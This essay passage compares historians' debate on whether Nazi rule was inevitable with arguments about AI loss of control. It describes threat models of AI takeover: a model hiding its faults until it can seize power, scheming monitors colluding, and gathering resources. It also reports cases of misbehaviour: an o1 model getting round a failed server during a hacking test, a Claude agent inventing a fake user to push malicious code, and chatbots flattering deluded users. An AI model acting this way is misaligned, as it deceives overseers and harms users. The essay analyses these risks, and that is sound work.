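Another reply is that defeat and occupation transformed Germany before the Federal Republic was founded. Germany had lost another world war, its army had ceased to exist, the Allies had formally abolished Prussia, and the Junkers east of the Elbe had lost their estates. These changes largely removed the conditions that Wehler blamed for Weimar's weakness, and democracy then lasted. This fits the moderate Sonderweg thesis rather well, though the long boom of the 1950s also made democracy more appealing.

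Nipperdey's argument is therefore best taken as a warning that a feature of the Empire did not necessarily help bring about the dictatorship just because it survived until 1933. A great deal survived until 1949 as well, so the historian also has to show that the feature made the dictatorship more likely.

### How fast the Nazi vote rose

Late events get much of their importance from the speed at which the Nazi vote changed.

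| Reichstag election | Nazi share of the vote | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | The economy was at its peak |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | The Depression had begun, and the first austerity decree was two months old |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | The banks had failed a year earlier, after which the government cut spending further |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | A new government had begun to ease austerity |

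The long-run conditions barely changed between 1928 and 1932, so they cannot by themselves explain why the Nazi vote share grew fourteenfold, though they may help explain why Germans reacted to the slump as they did. Economists have tried to separate the two kinds of cause by comparing places the crisis hit harder with places it hit less.

### The bank failure of 1931

In July 1931 Danatbank, the second-largest bank in Germany, collapsed. One of its biggest borrowers, the textile firm Nordwolle, had speculated badly and hidden the losses in a Dutch shell company. Danatbank had lent Nordwolle the equivalent of 80 percent of its own capital. Savers rushed to withdraw their money from other banks too, and the government closed the banks.

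Doerr and colleagues studied 209 cities with nearly 20 million inhabitants. Danatbank had a branch or close ties to local companies in 46 percent of them. Incomes in those cities fell by 7.8 percentage points more than in the others, where the drop was already severe. The Nazi vote rose almost everywhere between September 1930 and July 1932, by an average of 17.2 percentage points, but it rose by about 2.9 points more in the Danatbank cities. The comparison controls for region, population, religion and the share of manual workers. The two groups of cities had shown no such difference in elections before the bank failed, which makes it more likely that the failure caused the gap.

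Doerr and colleagues then divided the cities by their history of antisemitism. Danatbank's presence added 6 points to the Nazi gain in cities where antisemitic parties had won votes before 1914, and 1.9 points elsewhere. The results were almost the same when they used past pogroms as the measure, with 6.1 points in cities that had had a pogrom and 1.8 in the rest. The smaller effects are only weakly significant, so the bank failure may have done little for the Nazis in cities without a record of antisemitism.

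The collapse of Dresdner Bank, also in 1931, helps to explain why. Incomes fell about as much in cities where it did business, but the Nazis gained no clear advantage there. Danatbank was run by Jakob Goldschmidt, a prominent Jewish banker whom the Nazi press blamed for the whole crisis. Dresdner Bank also had Jewish managers, but the newspapers paid them far less attention. Many voters in the Danatbank cities seem to have responded to a story about whom to blame as well as to their loss of income.

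Old prejudice was not enough without the bank failure either. In cities with a history of antisemitism but no Danatbank, the Nazis generally did not gain more after July 1931 than elsewhere. The evidence for medieval pogroms has the same weaknesses here as in the persistence studies, but a much more recent measure, votes cast between 1890 and 1913, gives nearly the same result.

The effect was modest. An extra 2.9 points in 46 percent of the cities averages about 1.3 points across all of them, out of a total gain of 17.2. That figure excludes any effect the banking crisis had on the whole country, because a comparison between cities cannot detect an effect they all shared.

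### Austerity

Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree during the Depression. He hoped that visible German suffering would persuade other countries to end the reparations Germany had owed since the war. Between 1930 and 1932, central government spending fell by 14 percent in real terms, and state spending fell by 8 percent. After Brüning's last big decree in December 1931, Hitler published a pamphlet predicting that "this emergency decree will help my party to victory".

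In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021) tested whether he was right, using data from up to 98 cities and about a thousand districts over the four elections from 1930 to 1933. When a city's spending was one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies) lower, its Nazi vote was about 0.4 standard deviations higher. Cuts to health and welfare mattered most.

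City politicians might have cut more where the economy was worse, so the economy rather than the cuts could have led people to vote for the Nazis. To address this, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues looked at how much each city had relied on money from Berlin in 1929, before the cuts began. Cities that relied on it heavily lost more when Berlin reduced its payments, whatever their own politicians wanted. The estimated effect was slightly larger when they used only the differences in cuts that came from this reliance. They also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders, which had similar economies but different state budgets. Among 459 such districts, those in states with harsher austerity again voted more heavily for the Nazis.

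The results for taxes are less solid. Higher taxes on wages were associated with a higher Nazi vote only when the data included the March 1933 election, held when Hitler was already chancellor and his stormtroopers were terrorising opponents. With only the elections of 1930 and 1932, the link with wage taxes was close to zero, while the link with income taxes remained but was half as strong. The link with spending cuts did not depend on the 1933 election.

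Austerity appears to have helped the Nazis more widely than the Danatbank failure did. Its effect was similar in Catholic and Protestant areas, but larger in places with a Jewish community, in the countryside and in districts where the Nazis had done relatively well in 1928. Unemployed workers in the big cities were more likely to turn to the Communists. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues did not divide their cities by past antisemitism as Doerr and colleagues did, so we cannot tell from the two studies which crisis's effect depended more on it.

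Neither crisis explains the Nazis' first breakthrough. Their share of the vote rose by almost 16 points between 1928 and September 1930, nearly half of its total rise up to July 1932. The September 1930 election took place ten months before the banks failed, when austerity had only just started.

Causes that arose late may also have been hard to avoid. Economic historians still argue over whether Brüning had any alternative, since German states and cities could no longer borrow abroad after 1930. Some think the banking crisis would have happened even if every bank had been careful, because foreign lenders were already withdrawing their money. Still, the evidence shows that a German voter in 1928 could not have predicted the 1932 result from the country's past, because much depended on a slump, how the government responded and whom people blamed.

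### January 1933

By the end of 1932 the Nazis were losing support. They lost two million votes in November, and HistoryNet's review of Turner's *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* notes that they did even worse in state and local elections soon afterwards. The Kirkus review of the book adds that the party was quarrelling internally. On New Year's Day 1933 respected journals were calling Hitler a spent force, according to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books. He became chancellor on 30 January, although there had been no national election in between.

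Turner's book follows that month day by day. At the start of the month, the chancellor was General Kurt von Schleicher, who had helped bring down Franz von Papen and replaced him in December. Papen wanted revenge, and on 4 January he met Hitler at a banker's house in Cologne to discuss a government without Schleicher. The meeting mattered because President Hindenburg, who distrusted Hitler, was fond of Papen and still listened to him.

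Hitler then had to decide whether to settle for less than the chancellorship, as his party's chief organiser, Gregor Strasser, had wanted. He held out. On 15 January the Nazis won 39.5 percent of the vote in Lippe, a tiny state with about 100,000 voters where they had campaigned with the effort of a national campaign, and they presented the result as a comeback. A week later Hitler met the president's son, Oskar, and the president's chief of staff, Otto Meissner, at a villa in Berlin, and Papen accepted that Hitler would have to be chancellor.

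Schleicher still had a way to stay in office. On 23 January he asked Hindenburg to dissolve the Reichstag and put off new elections beyond the constitutional limit of sixty days. Hindenburg had been ready to do this for Papen in December, but he refused Schleicher. Five days later he refused even a dissolution without the delay, and Schleicher resigned.

Papen now needed the support of Alfred Hugenberg, leader of the nationalist DNVP. Hugenberg wanted a place in the cabinet but objected to Hitler's demand for yet another election, which he rightly feared would strengthen the Nazis. Meanwhile a false rumour that the army was planning a coup made everyone hurry. On the morning of 30 January Hugenberg and Hitler were still arguing in Meissner's office while the president waited to swear them in, but Hugenberg gave way.

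Any of these men could have chosen differently. Turner accepted that the long-run causes may have been necessary. He thought they help explain how the Third Reich "became a possibility" but cannot explain how it became a reality.

But a series of lucky breaks does not prove that the result was unlikely, because Hitler might have reached power by another route. The Nazis were still the largest party, and together with the Communists they held more than half the seats, so no government committed to the republic could win a majority. Hindenburg was already 85 and died in August 1934. Hitler, who had won 37 percent in the presidential election of April 1932, would have been a strong candidate to succeed him. On the other hand, the economy was starting to recover, and another year of falling support might have split the party. Nobody can say with much confidence which would have mattered more.

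Turner himself did not think democracy was likely to survive. The entry on *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* in Uchronia, a catalogue of alternative histories, summarises his closing discussion of what might have happened under a military dictatorship instead. In that scenario, a war with Poland over territory would still have been likely, but Britain and France would have stayed out of it, and there would have been no Auschwitz.

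Whether 1933 was settled in advance depends on which event "1933" refers to. By January of that year, the end of parliamentary democracy was far more likely than Hitler's appointment, and the Holocaust was less certain still. AI forecasts also need to distinguish between outcomes, because an argument that loss of control is likely does not by itself show that extinction is likely.

### The Empire's 150th anniversary

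The argument over the Empire intensified again in 2020, shortly before the 150th anniversary of its founding. Hedwig Richter, a historian at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, published *Demokratie. Eine deutsche Affäre* ("Democracy: A German Affair"), followed in 2021 by a short book on the Empire as a time of reform. She presented German democracy as part of an international development. In her account, Germans under the Kaiser voted in large numbers, campaigned for women's rights and improved conditions for the poor. She covered colonial violence and antisemitism, but treated them as a dark side of modern mass politics that other Western countries shared.

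Eckart Conze, a historian in Marburg, took the opposite view in *Schatten des Kaiserreichs* ("Shadows of the Empire"), also published in 2020. He stressed that Bismarck had founded the Empire through war and that its authoritarian and militarist features burdened German politics long afterwards. He also worried that nationalists on the right were now looking for a German past they could be proud of. He thought the friendlier picture made it too easy to forget who had held power, but he was not reviving the idea that the Empire led straight to Hitler.

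The two sides often described the same institutions. Turnout in Reichstag elections rose from 51 percent in 1871 to 85 percent in 1912, when the Social Democrats became the largest party. In December 1913, after soldiers had unlawfully arrested civilians in the Alsatian town of Zabern, the Reichstag condemned the chancellor's response by 293 votes to 54. Someone who agrees with Richter can cite the size of the majority and the public outrage behind it, while someone who agrees with Conze can cite the fact that the chancellor stayed in office.

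In a 2001 lecture at the German Historical Institute London, even Heinrich August Winkler, a prominent defender of the Sonderweg thesis, called the Empire a contradictory structure that was also part of the history of German democracy. He still thought it important to ask what had made Germany different from the Western democracies, but much less important whether historians called the answer a Sonderweg.

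The quarrel sharpened because it overlapped with a legal dispute. The former royal family, the Hohenzollerns, wanted compensation for property they had lost in eastern Germany after 1945. German law bars compensation if the former owner gave the Nazis substantial support, so historians were soon arguing about the Kaiser's eldest son, Crown Prince Wilhelm, who had publicly backed Hitler in the 1932 presidential election. The head of the family dropped the compensation claims in 2023, and in 2025 the family and the government settled a separate dispute over art and furniture. No court ever had to rule on how much the crown prince had helped Hitler.

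## The case that loss of control of AI is nearly certain

Yudkowsky and Soares make their case for near-certainty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. This claim goes further than loss of control, so a reader can accept most of the argument without accepting that everyone would die.

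Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has four steps. First, training gives an AI aims that nobody chose. Second, very few of the aims it could end up with include any concern for human welfare. Third, a system far more capable than people could pursue its aims against their wishes. Fourth, if developers get this wrong once, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares also have to explain how anyone can be confident about a machine that does not exist yet.

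### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky and Soares think that what happens to humanity if someone builds a superintelligence soon is an "easy call", their term for an outcome that is predictable even when the details are "hard calls". For example, you can predict that your lottery ticket will lose even though nobody can predict next week's winning numbers. An ice cube dropped into hot water will have melted ten minutes later, even though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a friendly review, counts these examples among the best parts of their book.

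It is hard to predict when dangerous AI will be developed. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, notes that the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready in six years. Forecasts about AI have also been unsteady. In 2021, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049. In 2022 their estimate was 2037, and in 2023 it was 2033.

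The route to loss of control is also hard to predict. The second part of the book tells a story in which an AI takes over and kills everyone, but in *Resources for Part II* Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the story is not a prediction, because even if each turn may be plausible, the story as a whole becomes very unlikely after a few turns. They are confident about the ending because "many paths lead to the same destination". Similarly, someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, cannot predict its moves, or she would play as well as it does. But she can predict that she will lose.

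Easy calls sometimes fail. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived a fall of about ten kilometres when her plane broke up in the air in 1972, though anyone would have predicted her death. Quirk also objects that the ice cube example suggests the certainty of a law of nature. We can predict that a lottery ticket will lose because we can count the possible combinations, and that ice will melt because we have all seen it happen. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares can describe its effects as an easy call only if the four steps are sound.

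### Why an AI would have aims that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow AIs rather than craft them. Engineers start with a network containing hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and train it to predict something, such as the next word of a text. A procedure called gradient descent works out whether a slightly larger or smaller value of each weight would have made the right answer more probable, and adjusts the weight accordingly. After enough repetitions, the network performs well. The engineers designed only this procedure. They did not write the network's aims into it, and they cannot determine those aims by reading the weights.

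When Yudkowsky and Soares say that such a network has aims, they are describing its behaviour. The chess engine Stockfish "wants" to win in the sense that, whatever its opponent does, it finds another way to play for a win. MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's position, argues that AI companies will go on producing this kind of persistence because a system that stops at the first obstacle cannot manage a large engineering project. *Book Review*, a largely approving discussion of the book, gives an example from a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to get a piece of text from a server that had accidentally failed to start. It found a way to start the server so that the server handed over the text.

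Persistence would do no harm if the AI's aims were good, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they will be, mainly because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate well and had many children, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat and a desire for sex rather than a desire to spread their genes. These desires had the right effects until people became clever enough to invent junk food and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect training to produce aims that match what the developers want only until the AI becomes capable enough to find better ways of satisfying those aims.

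Soares thinks this is already visible in chatbots. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, he discusses chatbots that have encouraged users who were losing touch with reality. If someone asks the chatbots what to do about such a person, they correctly answer that the person should get some sleep, but when they talk to such a person themselves, they may tell him that he is the chosen one. Soares concludes that training has given the chatbots shallow drives, perhaps towards winning approval, that usually look like helpfulness.

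Greenberg objected that developers have much better control of GPT-5 than they had of GPT-3. Soares answered that this supports neither side, because an AI that cares about people and an AI with strange aims that happen to coincide with what its trainers reward will both behave well in training. We can distinguish them only in cases where they would act differently, and he thinks the odd cases favour his view. He is right about what kind of evidence matters. But if odd cases support his theory, then finding fewer of them as models improve must count against it, at least a little.

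### Why most aims would leave no room for people

In this argument, an AI could kill people without hating them. Whatever its aim, it will usually achieve more of it with more energy, materials and computers, and less of it if someone switches it off or changes the aim. MIRI concludes that a superintelligence with almost any aim would try to gain resources and stop people from interfering. People need air, water, food and sunlight, and the AI could put the same matter and energy to other uses. People might also threaten it by building a rival superintelligence. Even if the AI ignored people, heat from its factories could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

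One hopeful reply draws on the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that a country that is better at making everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one. A superintelligence might therefore find it worthwhile to keep people around as trading partners. MIRI answers that the law no longer protects the weaker side when the stronger one gains more by taking what it has. After inventing the car, people stopped trading with horses and turned many of the surplus animals into glue.

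Another hope is that an AI trained on human writing would care about people at least slightly. Even a millionth of the universe's resources would be plenty for us. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI would have to care in exactly the right way. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Or it might keep people alive but force them to live by the values of the 2020s forever. In this last case humanity loses control but survives, so the reply supports the claim that we would lose control better than it supports the claim of extinction in the book's title.

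They accept that developers could hit this narrow target in principle, perhaps by building an AI that tries to do what people mean. But they think developers are unlikely to hit it if they rush and nobody understands how their AIs work.

The claim that most possible aims are bad for us matters only if training picks aims somewhat at random, and developers do decide what to reward and what text to use. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 post by one of Soares's colleagues, responds that a system can learn to imitate people without becoming like them, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being a cloud. It argues that human kindness depends on complicated machinery in the brain, and that nothing in the training would make an AI develop the same machinery. This is a reason to expect strange aims, but it does not tell us how strange. If training comes reasonably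 close to what developers intend, it hardly matters how many other aims were possible.

### Why people would lose

MIRI suggests imagining, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Every week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but argues that they could plan each one as carefully as engineers plan a space probe. They could also work with tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can build and test things faster than full-sized factories. They would have no reason to reveal themselves before they were ready, and if they tried several plans at once, only one would have to succeed.

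It is hard to predict how a superintelligence would defeat people, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it is easy to predict that it could. Quirk is less sure that it would turn on people but agrees that it could defeat them. This step of the argument is the hardest to dispute because it is close to true by definition, although winning a war also depends on things other than intelligence.

How quickly AI would get from human level to that point is much less clear. MIRI claims that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it vastly outperforms people. Its favourite example is the board game Go, where AI went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest within a year. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, took three days to teach itself to play better than any human. But programmers had been writing Go programs for decades before one could challenge a professional.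 In chess, programs took about thirty years to go from first beating an amateur in a tournament to beating the world champion in 1997. If AI stayed near human level for even a few years, researchers could study it and perhaps use it to make later systems safer.

### Why there would be only one try

Engineers usually learn from failure. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers will lose that chance at what they call the gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, the AI is too weak to resist correction, so developers can test it and fix what goes wrong. After it, the AI could kill everyone if it tried, so the developers' safety measures have to work the first time.

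They compare the problem to those of space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Engineers cannot test a space probe in exactly the conditions it will meet, or retrieve it when it fails. A runaway process in a nuclear reactor can move faster than its operators can respond. People who defend computer networks have to expect an intelligent attacker to look for a way around every safeguard. They think a superintelligence would combine all these difficulties, and that its developers would understand it less well than engineers understand probes or reactors.

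Tests run before an AI is able to take over are less reassuring than they seem, because the AI's situation changes once it can. MIRI compares such tests to watching someone play a board game to find out whether he would abuse real power. An AI with strange aims would have good reason to behave well until it could take over. Even if a company saw the danger in its own system and stopped, less careful competitors could continue.

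This step is strong if the AI changes a lot as it crosses the gap, and weaker if it changes only slightly. A bridge that has carried a 20-tonne lorry will probably carry a 21-tonne one. Gradual progress would divide the change into many small ones, giving developers more chances to find faults. But at some point they would still have to trust a system that could defeat them if they were wrong, and an AI, unlike a bridge, might have a motive to hide its faults.

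### Soares's list of hurdles

Soares put a number on his pessimism in July 2022, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Some readers had supposed that catastrophe required a long chain of unlikely events. He answered that survival did, and that ruin was more than 90 percent likely within our lifetimes. "Disjunctive" here means that any one of several failures would be enough. In what he called a toy model, these were some of the things that had to go right:

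- There has to be a way to use an early AGI to protect the world from more dangerous ones. A leading organisation has to know of it, accept it and have time to build the AGI safely before its rivals, and governments must not get in the way.
- Researchers have to foresee every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- The organisation has to tell real solutions from fake ones under intense pressure, notice warning signs, and keep its technology from leaking out.

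Soares himself pointed out that these hurdles are not independent. A civilisation that clears one is probably competent, and so more likely to clear the rest. He accepted that the chance of survival was therefore higher than the product of the separate chances, and that it could not be lower than the chance that he was wrong about how competent people would be.

But he thought he was probably right about that. He argued that the hurdles were correlated, largely because the world handles most things badly. As an example, he said that during the COVID-19 pandemic the US government had banned private tests and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He therefore expected little from a "warning shot", a smaller AI disaster that might frighten governments into acting. He wrote that his argument would be overturned if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it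 seemed to be about everything else. His confidence therefore depends heavily on a single judgement about people and institutions, even though his list of hurdles is long.

His later statements are about as confident but depend on a different condition. The 2022 figure was for misaligned AI overall and already allowed for ways around the problem, such as building digital copies of human brains first. In *The Problem*, which dates from late 2024 or after, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Soares told Greenberg in October 2025 that building superintelligence soon with anything like modern methods would be "a death sentence". *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's March interview with him, says in its introduction that the present path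 will "almost certainly" end our species, but those are the host's words.

The proposed way to avoid loss of control has changed more than the level of confidence that it will happen. Most of the 2022 hurdles concern a careful organisation that builds a safe AGI and uses it to save the world. The main hope in *The Problem* and the book is that nobody builds a superintelligence until people understand far more about how to do it safely.

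Yudkowsky dislikes reducing the risk of AI catastrophe to a single number. In remarks collected in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he compares the social role of such numbers to that of astrological signs. He thinks the numbers distract people from the factual questions that should decide the matter.

### Which parts rest on trends

The charge against the Sonderweg historians was about trends, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on trends less than one might expect. They do cite the speed of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in July 2025. But fast progress is mainly a reason to act soon. Their central claim is about what will happen if someone builds a superintelligence, and it would be no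 less true if building one took another fifty years with the same methods.

Some observations support the claim about aims, such as the behaviour of chatbots towards disturbed users. The claim also relies on a comparison with evolution, which is a single case and a different process from gradient descent. The other steps are that nearly any aim gives an AI a use for resources, that a much more capable opponent wins, and that an AI able to resist correction may do so. These rest mostly on general reasoning about capable agents. Showing that a trend has flattened would not refute such reasoning, and there is not yet a superintelligence to confirm it against. A reviewer for Lawfare calls the thesis unproven and says Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what will happen before the first superhuman AI arrives.

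Soares's low opinion of human institutions is the part of the case most like the Sonderweg thesis. Wehler thought that habits and elites inherited from the Empire left the Weimar Republic unable to cope with a crisis. Soares treats failures in handling the pandemic as a sign of how governments and companies will behave in another crisis. MIRI adds the example of OpenAI, which in July 2023 announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence and disbanded it ten months later, after a wave of resignations.

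Nipperdey's objection to looking back from 1933 has some force here. The pandemic response included blunders over testing, but it also produced effective vaccines within a year, and someone who started from the vaccines would expect more of people in an emergency. Soares could fairly reply that vaccine makers can fail and try again, while the hurdles he describes allow no second attempt.

### A conditional claim

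Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim and do not think the future is fixed. Similarly, someone who warned Hindenburg in January 1933 that nobody would be able to remove Hitler once he was chancellor would not have been saying that Hindenburg was bound to appoint him. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) summarises their argument as saying that the "current trajectory" to superintelligent AI will kill everyone, which leaves open the possibility of changing course.

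They want governments to change it by stopping the development of superintelligence. MIRI calls for an effective worldwide ban and, as a first step, an "off switch", the ability to shut down the most advanced AI projects everywhere. Governments would track the specialised hardware, confine advanced work to a few monitored sites and agree in advance who could order a shutdown. MIRI thinks the delay might have to last several generations of researchers. Quirk reports that the book presents this as much cheaper than fighting the Second World War.

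This belief in human choice is older than the pessimism. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that they did not see their job as predicting whether things would go well or badly, and that trying to intervene would be pointless if the outcome were predetermined. Soares's colleague at MIRI was still making a similar point in 2023, calling the situation "extremely dire, but not hopeless". The colleague would even have been optimistic on learning that AGI was two hundred years away.

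The condition can greatly change the overall odds. Suppose a forecaster thinks a superintelligence built with present methods would be 95 percent likely to end in disaster, but sees a 40 percent chance that governments will prevent anyone from building one that way. Her overall estimate is then 57 percent, well short of near-certainty. In 2022, Soares's estimate was above 90 percent even without the condition, because he expected little of governments and companies.

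The condition also needs to be more precise. If developers build a superintelligence in 2035 with somewhat different methods and nobody dies, Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the methods had changed enough for their warning not to apply. To rule that out, they would have to specify in advance which changes count. MIRI's partial answer is that nobody should build a superintelligence until scientists agree that people can do so without destroying themselves.

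## The case that the outcome of AI development is still open

People who reject the near-certainty claim agree on little else. Some put the risk of losing control at a few percent. Paul Christiano thinks it could be as high as one in two within three years, and he wants AI companies to halt part of their research now.

### From a few percent to a coin flip

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He has since led AI safety work for the US government and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks about these risks as a private citizen. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He means that AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person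 trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano called the chance "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes the chance is lower, because he hopes governments will slow development.

In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the coming year nearer 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly more than 10 percent if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires a superintelligence, and "significantly more than 10 percent" means 15 or 20 percent, then a superintelligence built in the next year would have about a 50 percent chance of taking over within that year. The chance would be higher if it included later takeovers. Christiano also thinks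 that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, but he hopes AI systems will find a solution as they improve.

This view is alarming, but it leaves a real chance that people stay in control. His proposal is also narrower than MIRI's worldwide ban. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can keep others from stealing them. He admits that few people agree with him.

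At the other extreme, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6 percent in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He calls himself a "rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but he thinks a misaligned superintelligence is more likely to kill you than a car accident is. His estimate has no deadline, while Christiano's covers three years of development at full speed, so the gap between their views is even wider than it looks.

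### Five chances to avert a catastrophe

The blogger reached 2.6 percent by listing five points where something could avert the catastrophe. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes the list in a reply and checked his reading of it with the blogger. Each chance in the table is conditional on everything above it having failed.

| What could avert catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that catastrophe is still ahead |
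|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training gives AI acceptable aims | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods, and developers use them | 70% | 8.1% |
| AI does something frightening, and governments shut it down and ban it | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The blogger trusts ordinary training because present models seem friendly and developers can punish behaviour they dislike. If that fails, researchers can run the same model many times, offer it fake opportunities to misbehave and read its written reasoning. He also expects an AI to try something terrible before it is strong enough to succeed, which could turn countries against AI as Chernobyl turned them against nuclear power. Finally, he suggests that even a very intelligent AI might be unable to take over the world, since John von Neumann,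 perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have done so.

Harms objects to the method because anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a middling probability. More specifically, he argues that the blogger counts the same evidence twice. The second 70 percent applies only if ordinary training has already failed, but the blogger's reasons for hope in that case include using reinforcement learning to direct the AI's drives. Together, the two figures imply a 91 percent chance that developers solve alignment, which sounds much bolder than 70 percent.

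Harms most strongly criticizes the idea that a frightening incident would save us. The AI would have to be scary, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. Even if each of these five things were 80 percent likely, all five would happen only about a third of the time. Countries are still building nuclear reactors despite Chernobyl. Harms thinks governments would be more likely to take over the research themselves and race one another.

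He also argues that a ban does not count against the book, which is about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence. This is a fair point, and it brings the two sides slightly closer. Without government shutdowns, the blogger's other figures imply a 7 percent chance of catastrophe once AI could seize power. Harms thinks anyone who puts the chance below 5 percent if someone builds a superintelligence is overconfident or uninformed.

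But 7 percent is still far below 90. With no ban, a forecaster could get above 90 percent only by lowering the chances of ordinary training, better methods and human resistance working to about 3 percent each. Disaster could also come from people deliberately misusing an obedient AI (which the blogger himself puts at about 8 percent), a single rogue system among many safe ones, or people gradually handing over power to keep up with competitors. These routes raise the total risk above 2.6 percent, but they do not show that alignment is almost sure to fail.

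Harms does not expect readers to become nearly certain. He thinks a non-expert who finishes this short book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares is making a mistake. He attributes their pessimism to many years of looking for solutions and finding none.

### Whether today's failures are bounded

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks things will more likely than not go well, partly because of the way current models fail. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), he argues that their misalignment is "bounded". A model may misunderstand its task, follow its instructions too literally and miss the point, or pursue the task so eagerly that it breaks rules the user obviously wanted it to keep. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, relates an example Christiano gave in Toronto, in which a Claude agent invented a fake user to help persuade a software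 maintainer to accept malicious code. The agent behaved badly, but it was still trying to complete the challenge its testers had set.

Barak says current models generally do not pretend to work on one task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal of their own. Researchers call this behavior scheming, and most stories about an AI takeover involve it.

The distinction matters because companies want to use AI to monitor AI. Suppose a company has one model write software and another check it for sabotage. If both are schemers, they may cooperate against the company, and adding more monitors of the same kind will not help. If their failures are bounded, the monitor may miss sabotage, but not in order to protect the other model. Adding monitors then improves the company's odds of catching sabotage. If each one misses a fifth of the sabotage, and their mistakes are independent, three together will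 miss less than 1 percent. The company also has no special reason to distrust strong models, so it can choose a monitor stronger than the model being watched.

Barak does not define bounded misalignment precisely or try to prove that it is the main kind, and he accepts that scheming may emerge as models become more capable. But he takes some comfort from an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old geometry conjecture. A summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, so models can already carry out long plans, apparently without scheming.

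He also considers that models may already be scheming too well for anyone to notice. His answer is to monitor them throughout training, which should catch scheming early if models are bad at it at first. But the monitors are AI models too, and if they started scheming at about the same time as the models they watch, they would become unreliable just when the company most needed them.

Barak's remaining worry is that AI systems will help build their successors. He expects misalignment to grow or shrink during this process, because he thinks it would be a strange coincidence if it stayed exactly constant. To use invented numbers, if each generation were 10 percent less misaligned than the one before, about 12 percent of the original misalignment would remain after twenty generations, but if each were 10 percent more misaligned, there would be nearly seven times the original amount. Barak believes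 developers can make misalignment shrink with enough effort and money and without new discoveries, but he says this remains to be seen.

If he is right, fairly small differences in how carefully companies work now could decide the outcome, much as Turner thought the choices of a few men in January 1933 decided who governed Germany. Nobody has shown that misalignment is growing from one generation to the next, though someone who knew for certain that it was could reasonably be very pessimistic.

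### The charge that nobody can test the theory

Barak and the blogger both rely on how present models behave, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider poor evidence about a superintelligence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that discounting this evidence is the main flaw in the near-certainty case. They have an interest in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, as they note, critics say will destroy the world, but their argument deserves a reply.

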